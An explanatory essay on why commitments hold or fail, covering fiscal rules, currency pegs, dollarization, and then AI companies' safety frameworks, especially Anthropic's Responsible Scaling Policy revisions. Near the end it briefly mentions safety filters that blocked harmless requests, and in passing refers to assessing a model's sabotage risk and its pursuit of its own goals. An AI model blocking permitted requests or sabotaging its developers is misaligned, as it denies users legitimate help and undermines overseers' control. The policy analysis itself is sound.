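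Germany did something similar before the euro began. In 1995 it took over debts from the agency that had run East Germany's state companies, adding more than 6 per cent of GDP to its own debt. Germany's statistical office wanted to count the sum in the deficit as well. Theo Waigel, the finance minister, objected, and the EU's statistical agency agreed with him.

Von Hagen and Wolff found almost no correlation (−0.03) from 1980 to 1997 between deficits and stock-flow adjustments, which are changes in debt that deficits don't explain. From 1998, when the pact became binding, to 2003, the correlation was −0.53, so countries with larger unexplained increases in debt tended to report smaller deficits. In their main statistical model, each extra percentage point of GDP in stock-flow adjustments went with a deficit about a quarter of a point lower after 1998, but not before.

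The effect was much stronger for the part of the deficit caused by the business cycle, which stock-flow adjustments offset almost completely. This fits a theory by the economist Gian Maria Milesi-Ferretti, in which governments weigh the embarrassment of being caught against the drawbacks of obeying the rule. In a recession, obeying means raising taxes or cutting spending when doing so is most harmful, so hiding the deficit becomes more attractive.

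Six years of data from 15 countries cannot prove that governments meant to deceive. Finland, for example, had large adjustments because it used budget surpluses to buy assets. But the results held when von Hagen and Wolff left out Finland, Sweden and Luxembourg, when they left out Greece, whose figures were unreliable, and when they left out France and Germany.

The rules may still have reduced borrowing. In one version of the analysis, annual debt growth was almost 3 percentage points of GDP lower after 1998 than before, even allowing for the stock-flow adjustments. Part of that improvement may have come from the strong economy of the late 1990s and the cuts governments had already made to qualify for the euro.

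## Commitments that held under pressure

A list of collapses like Britain's, Argentina's and Brazil's can't show how often such commitments fail, because it leaves out the ones that held.

### How long fixed exchange rates last

Bleaney (2017) recalls that the currency crises of the 1990s made economists pessimistic about fixed exchange rates. In 1995 Obstfeld and Rogoff wrote that only a handful of countries had kept a tightly fixed rate for five years or more, apart from small tourist economies, oil states and dependent territories.

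Klein and Shambaugh (2006), in *The Nature of Exchange Rate Regimes*, examined 125 countries from 1973 to 2004. They treated a currency as fixed for a year if it stayed within 2 per cent of a set rate against another currency, and they counted each unbroken run of such years as one peg. Of the 398 pegs, 44 per cent lasted a single year and 30 per cent lasted five years or more.

Counting each peg once gives heavy weight to short ones. Suppose one country keeps a peg for 30 years and another has ten pegs that last a year each. Ten of the eleven pegs are short, but the long one accounts for 30 of the 40 total years of pegging. When Klein and Shambaugh counted by country and year instead, 82 per cent of fixed rates survived into the next year and 55 per cent lasted at least five more years. A new peg had a 56 per cent chance of reaching its second year, but one that had lasted three years had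 a more than 85 per cent chance of lasting a fourth.

Older pegs may be less likely to break because people come to trust them, or only because the weak ones break early. In 2000, 36 countries, including Hong Kong and Argentina, had pegs that were at least five years old. Long pegs also tend to do more damage when they break. Among countries that left pegs between 1980 and 2001, economic growth afterward was weaker the longer the peg had lasted.

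### How currency boards end

More than 70 currency boards have operated since Mauritius set up the first in 1849, most of them in British colonies. Ghosh, Gulde and Wolf (2018) report in *Currency Boards* that the older boards generally ended smoothly, with the country moving to another kind of fixed rate. The colonial boards are weak evidence that a currency board can bind a government, because a colony was not free to devalue anyway.

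Five countries set up currency boards in the 1990s, and only Argentina's collapsed. Bosnia's is still operating, and Estonia, Lithuania and Bulgaria gave theirs up to join the euro. Ghosh and colleagues find that currency boards bring inflation down quickly and that several good years follow. The outcome after that depends on whether the government uses those years to balance its budget and keep costs from rising too fast. Most governments did too little, and both Argentina and the Baltic states ended up in crisis.

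### How often governments keep fiscal rules

By the end of 2024, 122 economies had numerical limits on deficits, debt, spending or revenue (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, International Monetary Fund). Average compliance was about 60 per cent, according to *Fiscal Guardrails against Rising Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, Alonso and colleagues, 2025). Between 2009 and 2019, about 20 per cent of advanced economies and 40 per cent of emerging ones exceeded their deficit limits.

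In the 2010s, fewer than two countries a year, on average, had suspended their fiscal rules under an escape clause. The number jumped to 52 in 2020, was still 36 in 2023, and fell to 10 in 2024. A better test of the rules is whether governments later returned to their limits. Four years after the pandemic began, deficits still exceeded those limits in about 40 per cent of advanced economies and 60 per cent of emerging and developing ones, typically by 2 to 2.5 per cent of GDP. More than two-thirds of countries with fiscal rules changed them between 2020 and 2024, and Alonso and colleagues report that nearly half loosened their targets.

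The European Commission's *Compliance Tracker* compares each country's figures with the EU's four main budget rules and ignores legal exceptions. By this measure, member states complied in just over half of all cases between 1998 and 2021. Sweden, Denmark and Estonia complied at least two-thirds of the time, while France, Italy, Greece and Portugal complied a third of the time or less. Compliance with the deficit limit rose in booms and fell in slumps. In 2007, just before the financial crisis, more than 80 per cent of countries met both the deficit and debt rules, which made public finances look safer than they were.

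These rates don't show whether the rules changed what governments did. Voters who dislike deficits are more likely to elect careful governments and also more likely to want a fiscal rule, so countries with rules might have borrowed less anyway. *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (2018) combined 30 studies and found that rules restrain budgets on average, but the effect became too uncertain to be statistically significant after allowing for this problem and for journals' preference for positive results. A later survey, *The Economic Consequences of Fiscal Rules* (2023), concluded that rules do reduce deficits, spending and borrowing costs. López-Villavicencio (2024) found that EU countries did not need strong rules to achieve better fiscal discipline.

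### Hong Kong since 1983

In September 1983 the Hong Kong dollar fell to a record low while Britain and China were negotiating over the territory's future. On 17 October the government fixed the exchange rate at 7.80 to the US dollar and restored a currency board. The banks that issue Hong Kong's notes must hand over US dollars at that rate to cover every note.

The most dangerous attack came during the Asian financial crisis. As in Argentina, heavy selling of the currency pushed up interest rates, which normally makes further selling too expensive. But high interest rates also push down share prices, and by 1998 speculators were betting against both the currency and shares.

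A speculator could sell futures on the Hang Seng share index, which earned HK$50 per contract for each point the index fell, and then sell Hong Kong dollars. The currency board defended the exchange rate by letting interest rates rise, which could push share prices down. If the index dropped by 1,000 points, the speculator made HK$50,000 on each contract, even if the exchange rate never moved.

Over two weeks in August 1998, the Hong Kong government bought shares worth HK$118 billion (about US$15 billion), which pushed up the stock index and caused losses for those betting on its fall. In September the monetary authority made it easier for banks to borrow overnight, so that modest sales of the currency would no longer cause such sharp jumps in interest rates. None of this was in the original design, and critics objected to a government buying shares in private companies. But Hong Kong could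 pay for it because its foreign reserves of more than US$90 billion were over three times the money the currency board had to back, and the government had almost no debt.

Hong Kong's prices and wages then adjusted, whereas Argentina's had adjusted too slowly. Consumer prices fell by about 14 per cent between 1998 and 2004, and home prices fell by more than 60 per cent from their 1997 peak. In 2002 the government passed a law cutting civil servants' pay. People still suffered as output shrank by almost 6 per cent in 1998 and unemployment passed 8 per cent in 2003.

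The exchange rate has little legal protection. Hong Kong's constitution, the Basic Law, requires full reserves behind the currency but does not set the rate, which the government can change without a vote in the legislature. The support of officials and businesses protects it. Hong Kong's economy depends on foreign trade and finance, and a steady rate against the US dollar helps with both.

### Estonia, Lithuania and Bulgaria

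Estonia fixed its new currency to the German mark in 1992. Lithuania fixed its own to the US dollar in 1994 and moved the peg to the euro in 2002. Bulgaria adopted a currency board in July 1997, a few months after prices had more than tripled in a single month. When the three countries joined the EU, they agreed to adopt the euro once they qualified, which required low inflation, a budget deficit of no more than 3 per cent of GDP and a stable exchange rate.

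In the boom before 2008, Estonian and Lithuanian households and firms borrowed heavily in euros, mostly from Nordic-owned banks. As in Argentina, this made devaluation dangerous. When the global financial crisis hit, output fell by about 14 per cent in Estonia and 15 per cent in Lithuania in 2009 alone, more than Argentina lost in 2002. Unemployment reached almost 20 per cent in Estonia and about 18 per cent in Lithuania.

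Estonia and Lithuania cut spending and public wages instead of devaluing. In Estonia, average pay across the economy fell by about 5 per cent in 2009. The government kept the deficit under 3 per cent of GDP, so Estonia could join the euro in January 2011. Lithuania, which had failed to qualify in 2006 because its inflation was 0.1 percentage points too high, joined in 2015.

Bulgaria's recession was milder, but the country waited longer to adopt the euro. Its currency board survived the failure of a large bank in 2014 and seven parliamentary elections between 2021 and 2024. High inflation delayed entry more than once. Bulgaria adopted the euro on 1 January 2026, three weeks after its government resigned, and converted its currency at the rate the board had defended.

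Ghosh and colleagues credit the planned move to the euro with helping the Baltic currency boards survive. It rewarded governments for enduring the slump and gave savers a reason to expect no devaluation. But these countries had other advantages over Argentina. The Nordic parent banks kept lending to their Baltic branches, and many unemployed workers moved to richer EU countries. Estonia's public debt was below 10 per cent of GDP, so lenders had little reason to fear a default.

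### Switzerland's debt brake

Switzerland had a debt brake before Germany did. Almost 85 per cent of voters approved it in December 2001, and it took effect in 2003. Each year's federal spending limit is

spending limit = revenue × (normal output ÷ actual output).

If revenue is 80 billion francs and output is 2 per cent below normal, the spending limit is 81.6 billion and the government may run a deficit of 1.6 billion. If output is instead 2 per cent above normal, the limit is 78.4 billion and the government must run a surplus. At the start, the budget was so far from meeting this rule that parliament phased the rule in over several years.

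In an emergency, parliament can raise the limit if a majority of all members in each chamber agrees. It records the extra spending in a separate account, and under a law in force since 2010 it must offset that spending in later budgets, normally within six years. Parliament cannot loosen the constitutional rule by itself, because any change needs a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, Switzerland's regional governments.

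Swiss federal debt fell from about 124 billion francs in 2003 to 97 billion in 2019, or from roughly 25 to 13 per cent of GDP. The debt brake requires only a balanced budget over the business cycle, but the government usually spends less than it budgets and cannot carry the difference forward as extra spending. Some economists therefore consider the limit too tight.

The pandemic added about 30 billion francs of extraordinary spending. Paying that back in six years would have required large cuts, so in 2022 parliament extended the deadline to 2035. As in Germany, the extension took only an ordinary law.

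Demands on the budget have grown since then. In 2024 voters approved an extra monthly pension payment each year without deciding how to pay for it, and parliament wants to raise military spending to 1 per cent of GDP by 2032. Members of parliament proposed a 15-billion-franc fund for the army and Ukraine that would have bypassed the limit, but the upper house rejected it in June 2024. In January 2026 the government proposed temporarily raising value-added tax to pay for defence, whereas Germany had exempted most of its defence spending from its borrowing limit.

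Part of the explanation may be that the promise is easier for Switzerland to keep. It has no role in NATO's defence plans and started with little debt. Swiss voters may also dislike borrowing so much that their governments would have been careful even without the rule.

### Does adopting the dollar bind more tightly?

Abolishing the national currency and using the US dollar is a stricter commitment than a currency board. Ocampo (2025) argues in *Dollarization as an Effective Commitment Device with Time-Inconsistency Disease and Institutional Anomie* that it is also much harder to undo. Ending a currency board mainly hurts people with bank deposits, but ending dollarization means persuading everyone to swap their dollar bills for a currency they trust less.

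Ecuador adopted the dollar in January 2000. Annual inflation had averaged 36 per cent from 1980 to 1999, and it has averaged under 5 per cent since. Rafael Correa, president from 2007 to 2017, had opposed the policy as an economist and had more control over parliament and the courts than most presidents, but he never openly tried to end it. In early 2015, 85 per cent of Ecuadorians wanted to keep the dollar, so ending the policy would have meant defying voters who had re-elected him.

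Dollarization stopped Correa from changing the currency, but he still doubled public spending as a share of GDP, ran persistent deficits and used banks' reserves to help pay for them. Ecuador defaulted on its debt in 2008 and again in 2020, and income per person grew by only about 1.25 per cent a year after dollarization. El Salvador, which adopted the dollar in 2001, has also kept it, although its president, Nayib Bukele, tried to promote bitcoin as an alternative.

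Governments can also reverse dollarization, as Zimbabwe's did. It adopted foreign currencies, mainly the dollar, in 2009 after hyperinflation destroyed the national currency, and inflation averaged 4.5 per cent until 2018. But the government described the change as temporary from the start and said a national currency might return as early as 2012. It later ran large deficits, and from 2016 the central bank issued notes that it declared equal to a dollar. Bank balances labelled as dollars also came to exceed the dollars available to pay them out.

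In February 2019 the government turned those notes and balances into a new currency, which began trading at 2.5 to the US dollar, so a saver with $1,000 in the bank now had money worth about $400. In June the government banned the use of dollars for most payments within the country. Inflation reached 521 per cent in 2019, and output per person fell by 7.8 per cent that year and 6.9 per cent the next. A severe drought and the pandemic account for some of that loss.

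Ocampo thinks dollarization lasted in Ecuador because it was a democracy, where voters could punish a government that took away their dollars. Ecuador averaged 59 out of 100 on an index of electoral democracy between 2000 and 2021, while Zimbabwe averaged 27.5. Courts seem to matter less, since Ecuador scored lower than Zimbabwe on judicial limits to government power. But the comparison covers only four countries, and Ocampo has co-written a plan for dollarizing Argentina.

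Other economists think the drawbacks of dollarization are too great. Stephanie Schmitt-Grohé and Martín Uribe simulated the Mexican economy in 2001 and found that dollarization performed worse under shocks from abroad than any other policy they tested. Ocampo replies that such comparisons assume a competent, independent central bank, which countries with a history of high inflation seldom have. For such a country, dollarization is probably more binding than a currency board. But it doesn't stop a government from overspending, and overspending led Zimbabwe to abandon it.

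### Holders and failures compared

The table asks five questions about five commitments that held and five that did not.

| Commitment | Who can change the rule? | Do they gain from keeping it? | Does it allow for shocks? | Are breaches visible at once? | Is there a planned exit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Held** | | | | | |
| Hong Kong's board | The government | Yes, through trade and finance | No, but reserves are large | Yes | No |
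| Estonian, Lithuanian and Bulgarian boards | Parliament | Yes, through entry to the euro | No, but public debt was low | Yes | Yes, to the euro |
| Swiss debt brake | Voters and cantons | Mostly, since voters like low debt | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Ecuador's dollar | Government and parliament | Not always, but voters do | No | Yes | No |
| El Salvador's dollar | Government and parliament | Not always, but voters do | No | Yes | No |
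| **Gave way** | | | | | |
| Britain's gold standard | Parliament | Less as unemployment rose | Only for wars and panics | Yes | No |
| Argentina's board | Congress | Yes, until the recession dragged on | No | Partly, since provinces issued notes | No |
| German debt brake | Two-thirds of both chambers | The opposition more than the government | Yes, but not for lasting needs | No, a court had to rule | No |
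| Brazil's spending cap | Three-fifths of both chambers | Seldom | Yes, but not for rising pensions | Partly, since bills could wait | Only a review after ten years |
| Zimbabwe's use of the dollar | The government | Less as deficits grew | No | No, bank balances hid them | Yes, back to a national currency |

The commitments that held were not consistently harder to change than those that collapsed. Hong Kong's exchange rate has held with little legal protection, while Brazil's spending cap collapsed despite having plenty. The commitments that held did not all allow for shocks either. Hong Kong and Estonia had no such allowance in their rules, but survived because they had reserves or room to borrow outside them.

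The clearest difference between the commitments that held and those that collapsed is whether the people who can change the rule gain from keeping it, or at least answer to voters who do. This fits Telser's strict sense of self-enforcing. But this explanation is also the easiest to get wrong in hindsight, because anyone who knows that a rule lasted can find someone who benefited. The best evidence predates the outcome, as with the Swiss referendum and the Ecuadorian poll. Even so, Argentina's voters and politicians would also have seemed to gain from their currency peg in 1995, and it later collapsed.

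A planned exit from a commitment helps if it leads to a stronger one. The euro was harder to leave than a currency board, so savers had no reason to fear the change. Savers in Zimbabwe had good reason to fear their government's plan, because it led back to a currency that the government could print.

Ten cases are too few to show how much each answer matters, because five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers and most of those combinations have no case. The cases also differ in ways the table leaves out. Hong Kong, Switzerland, Estonia, Lithuania and Bulgaria all had low public debt when their crises began, and that may have helped their commitments hold as much as any feature of their rules did.

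Some commitments may have survived by luck. A commitment with a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year has about a 27 per cent chance of lasting 43 years, as Hong Kong's has. Among several equally risky commitments, one or two would probably last that long.

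## Promises by AI companies to pause or hold back

Safety promises by AI companies have as little formal protection as Hong Kong's exchange rate, because the company that makes a promise can usually rewrite it. Such a promise lasts only if the company still wants to keep it when doing so becomes difficult.

### Safety frameworks and what was meant to hold them

Most of these promises appear in safety frameworks, the policies in which frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models) specify which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. The promises are usually if-then commitments. For example, a company might promise that if a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company will not release it until it has filters that reliably block requests for that kind of help.

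Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

No court or regulator enforced the early frameworks. Their supporters expected companies to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own public standards. They also hoped that rivals would copy one another's safeguards and that governments would later turn common practice into law. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led Anthropic's work on the third version of its policy, has written that a voluntary pause without regulation was never a main goal.

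In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how responsible practices are supposed to spread among AI companies. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This gives companies a reason to adopt a popular safeguard, but less reason to keep one that has become expensive, unless recruits also stay away from companies that drop their promises.

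### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required stronger ones as the company's models became more capable. If a model was about to reach the next level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would pause its development and deployment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm, unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

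The 2023 version had a narrow escape clause. In an "extreme emergency", Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, for instance if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened the clause. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government for regulation.

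The wider clause was much easier to invoke than the gold standard's wartime exception, because outsiders had no good way to check how close a rival was to a threshold or how strong its safeguards were. The clause also did not require Anthropic to restore its safeguards later.

Version 2.0 relaxed other rules too. Anthropic (2026) reports that a review of the policy's first year found a few small lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days after its three-month deadline. The new version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that rushed tests were worse, but it loosened the rule soon after failing to meet it, as European governments had done with their deficit limits in 2005.

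In May 2025, the month it first put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect, Anthropic narrowed the security standard they had to meet so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, rather than from the few employees who could steal a model.

By early 2026 Anthropic was close to a more demanding threshold, which covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risk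 anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one.

### Version 3.0

The new threshold was part of a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic removed the wording that implied it would pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises, for example, to keep its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Much stronger security that could stop well-resourced states from stealing a model is now an industry-wide recommendation.

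Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model, which at the time meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay to match its competitors' safeguards if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe.

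If Anthropic has two rivals close behind it, one careful and the other careless, neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every rival is careful. The promises also lapse if Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are, which it expects to happen in many cases.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish more. It issues a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the overall danger from its public models and some it uses only internally, and gives its reasons for continuing. If those reasons rely heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk that rivals already create, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

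### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that total risk depends on what every developer does. Suppose three companies each add 10 units of risk. If one pauses, its customers, researchers and investors move to the other two, which grow faster and take less care. Each of them now adds 16 units, so total risk rises from 30 to 32. If all three pause, it falls to zero. With these numbers, even a company that cared only about safety would refuse to pause alone.

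The conclusion depends on the figure of 16, which nobody can measure. If the remaining companies added only 12 each, one company's pause would reduce the total from 30 to 24. Any developer can make this argument, including one that mainly wants to avoid an expensive delay. Anthropic conceded in its new policy that it had not yet faced such a situation, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

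Anthropic's second reason concerns its internal incentives. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a motive not to declare it. US budget officials had a similar motive to forecast low deficits under the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains why the pressure was growing. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the highest thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required security in that time without a pause in development, potentially lasting years, or an equivalent slowdown. This resembles the promise that becomes more tempting to break every period, except that Anthropic dropped its promise before the period in which it expected to break it.

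In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* adds that the company wanted several leading laboratories to agree on the terms, because a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to whichever company kept going. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments should set the rules.

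### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive after studying the new policy. They worried most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn attention from the public and perhaps regulators, but releasing a model after publishing a report that admits a high risk will not provoke the same reaction. An actual pause could also have convinced others that the danger was serious.

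Karnofsky disagrees with that last point, at least in the current political climate. He expects that a company that paused alone would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money. That is a guess about politics and could be wrong after a serious accident. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone might sometimes be right, but doubts that anyone can describe those circumstances well enough in advance to promise a pause.

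The GovAI researchers also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or board approval before it released models above a certain level. They noted that the new system relies mostly on self-reporting, because Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Outside review is required only if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has removed so much from the public report that readers can't judge its conclusions.

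In the policy's favour, they noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and that no other frontier developer explained its decisions in such a structured way. Their strongest argument was that dropping the promise openly was better than keeping one the company would not follow. If Anthropic had kept its promise, it would, in its own view, have lost the ability to do useful safety research. If it had kept the wording and used the escape clause, it would have been encouraged to understate how much risk it was adding.

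They also criticised Anthropic for not pushing harder for regulation, given that it considered collective action the main problem. Anthropic has since gone further, arguing in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that government should be able to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Anthropic followed its procedure in February, and it had always kept the right to revise the policy. But Karnofsky concedes that it had been easy to think the company was "binding [itself] to the mast", the same image of Ulysses that Elster used. Williams and Freund say that many people understood the promise to pause as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

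Like Germany with its debt brake, the company followed the rules for changing its promise but did not keep the promise people thought it had made. It could also change its policy far more easily than Germany could change its constitution, because the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose a revision and the board approves it after consulting the trust.

Anthropic seems to have faced little penalty for changing its promise. Some supporters lost trust in it, and several prominent safety researchers broke with it, although *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of them objected mainly to the company's part in speeding up AI that improves itself. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November. But the company mostly did not need money from the people who cared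 most about the promise, and it still raised $81 billion in the largest public offering on record.

### Revisions up to December 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, dated 8 July, as the newest on 2 December. Some changes strengthened the policy. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also disclose when it has removed something from a public report. But it now has to show the complete report to only 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, a change it attributed to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

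The threshold for a "highly capable" model has changed twice since February. In April, Anthropic clarified that the threshold meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example. If more computing power and better methods make training 9 times more effective in a normal year, a year of doubled progress makes it 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective.

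In July Anthropic added that a steady overall pace would not count toward the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Suppose progress would have fallen by half because the easy discoveries had run out, but AI tools kept it at its old rate. AI would then account for half of progress without crossing this part of the threshold. Anthropic argues that a steady pace gives little reason to expect an explosive one. A model would still cross the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

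The promises to delay and the compulsory outside review both depend on this definition. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic would have to delay if the threshold were crossed, but it also decides what counts as crossing it, and it has revised the definition while its models were taking over more of the work. The Next Web reported that by May Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software.

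In version 3.4, Anthropic also mentions pausing again. It writes that, in cases its two promises don't cover, it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This does not commit the company to anything.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

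Google DeepMind's provision is looser. In its 2025 framework, the company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them. It set no test for when this condition applied.

These clauses could help keep safeguards in place if every company expected its rivals to respond to any weakening. But a careful company can punish a careless rival only by weakening its own safeguards, which makes everyone less safe. If several companies have such clauses, one careless release could also lead each of them to relax its rules in turn. OpenAI's conditions offer some protection against this, though OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them.

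### How often companies weaken their frameworks

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how the frameworks change and how much of the change companies announce. Zhu collected every version he or she could retrieve from the twelve developers that had published a framework, seven of which had at least two numbered or dated versions. Zhu then compared twelve pairs of successive versions and recorded whether each of 710 commitments was unchanged, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or new.

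Zhu then checked whether a reader of the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would have learned of each material change. Under the strict standard, the account had to identify the change and its direction. Under the lenient standard, it only had to mention the general type of commitment. For example, if a company stopped promising outside tests before each release, "We removed our promise of outside testing" would meet both standards, but "we updated our approach to testing" would meet only the lenient one.

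Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75 per cent became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. In the eight pairs where the company had published an account of the revision, that account did not identify 64 per cent of material changes under the strict standard and 30 per cent under the lenient one. Under the strict standard, companies left out 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. The table shows the eight pairs.

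| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Unidentified, strict | Unidentified, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
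| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

The other four pairs came from Elon Musk's company xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with the previous text for every revision since version 2.2 except the largest, version 3.0.

Some of the unannounced changes were substantial. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by a doubling of the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. It replaced this with the vaguer "historical rates" while announcing that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. In its account of version 3.0, Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its promises, but did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

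The 75 per cent figure leaves out new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks as a whole became weaker. Across all twelve pairs, companies weakened, removed or moved 230 commitments and strengthened or added about 250. These totals don't settle the question either, because a new promise to publish a report doesn't make up for losing a promise to pause.

The coding is the study's main weakness. Claude models helped with the first round and carried out all the repeat checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed materially, but two of them matched the final codes poorly on whether a company had properly announced a change. That makes the 64 per cent figure less certain than the 75 per cent one.

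The 64 per cent figure also depends on how finely Zhu divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, 49 per cent of changes went unidentified under the strict standard and 20 per cent under the lenient one. Zhu stresses that none of this proves intent to hide anything, and that no comparison with other industries exists. Still, companies left out weakenings more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs.

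### What the law requires

California and the European Union now require companies to explain revisions to their frameworks. Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must review their frameworks at least once a year. They must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

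Zhu argues that a company can satisfy both rules with a general explanation that doesn't identify the promises it has dropped, and proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. Under the strict standard, the share of unidentified changes was 60 per cent in the three revisions before the California law took effect and 67 per cent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but there is no sign of improvement so far.

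California also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which is a stronger constraint than reputation alone. But each company writes its own framework and can change it, so the law enforces only the current version. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so it can change its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing the text that regulators enforce. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of the compliance framework, so outsiders cannot check its account of the changes.

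The EU code goes somewhat further, committing its signatories to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. The companies set the criteria for acceptable risk, though the AI Office can examine their reasoning.

### Promises kept at a cost

Frameworks have seldom forced a company to give up much, so there are few cases of a company making a large sacrifice to keep its word. Anthropic did activate its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, when it could no longer show convincingly that a new model was safe without them. Karnofsky believes the policy was decisive, because strong filters needed the cooperation of many teams with other priorities, and some customers complained when the filters blocked harmless requests. The promise gave the company a deadline for difficult work that it was able to finish.

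Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department was a harder test, though it concerned how customers could use its models, not whether to build them. Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, but did not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused the same week it published version 3.0. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic went to court.

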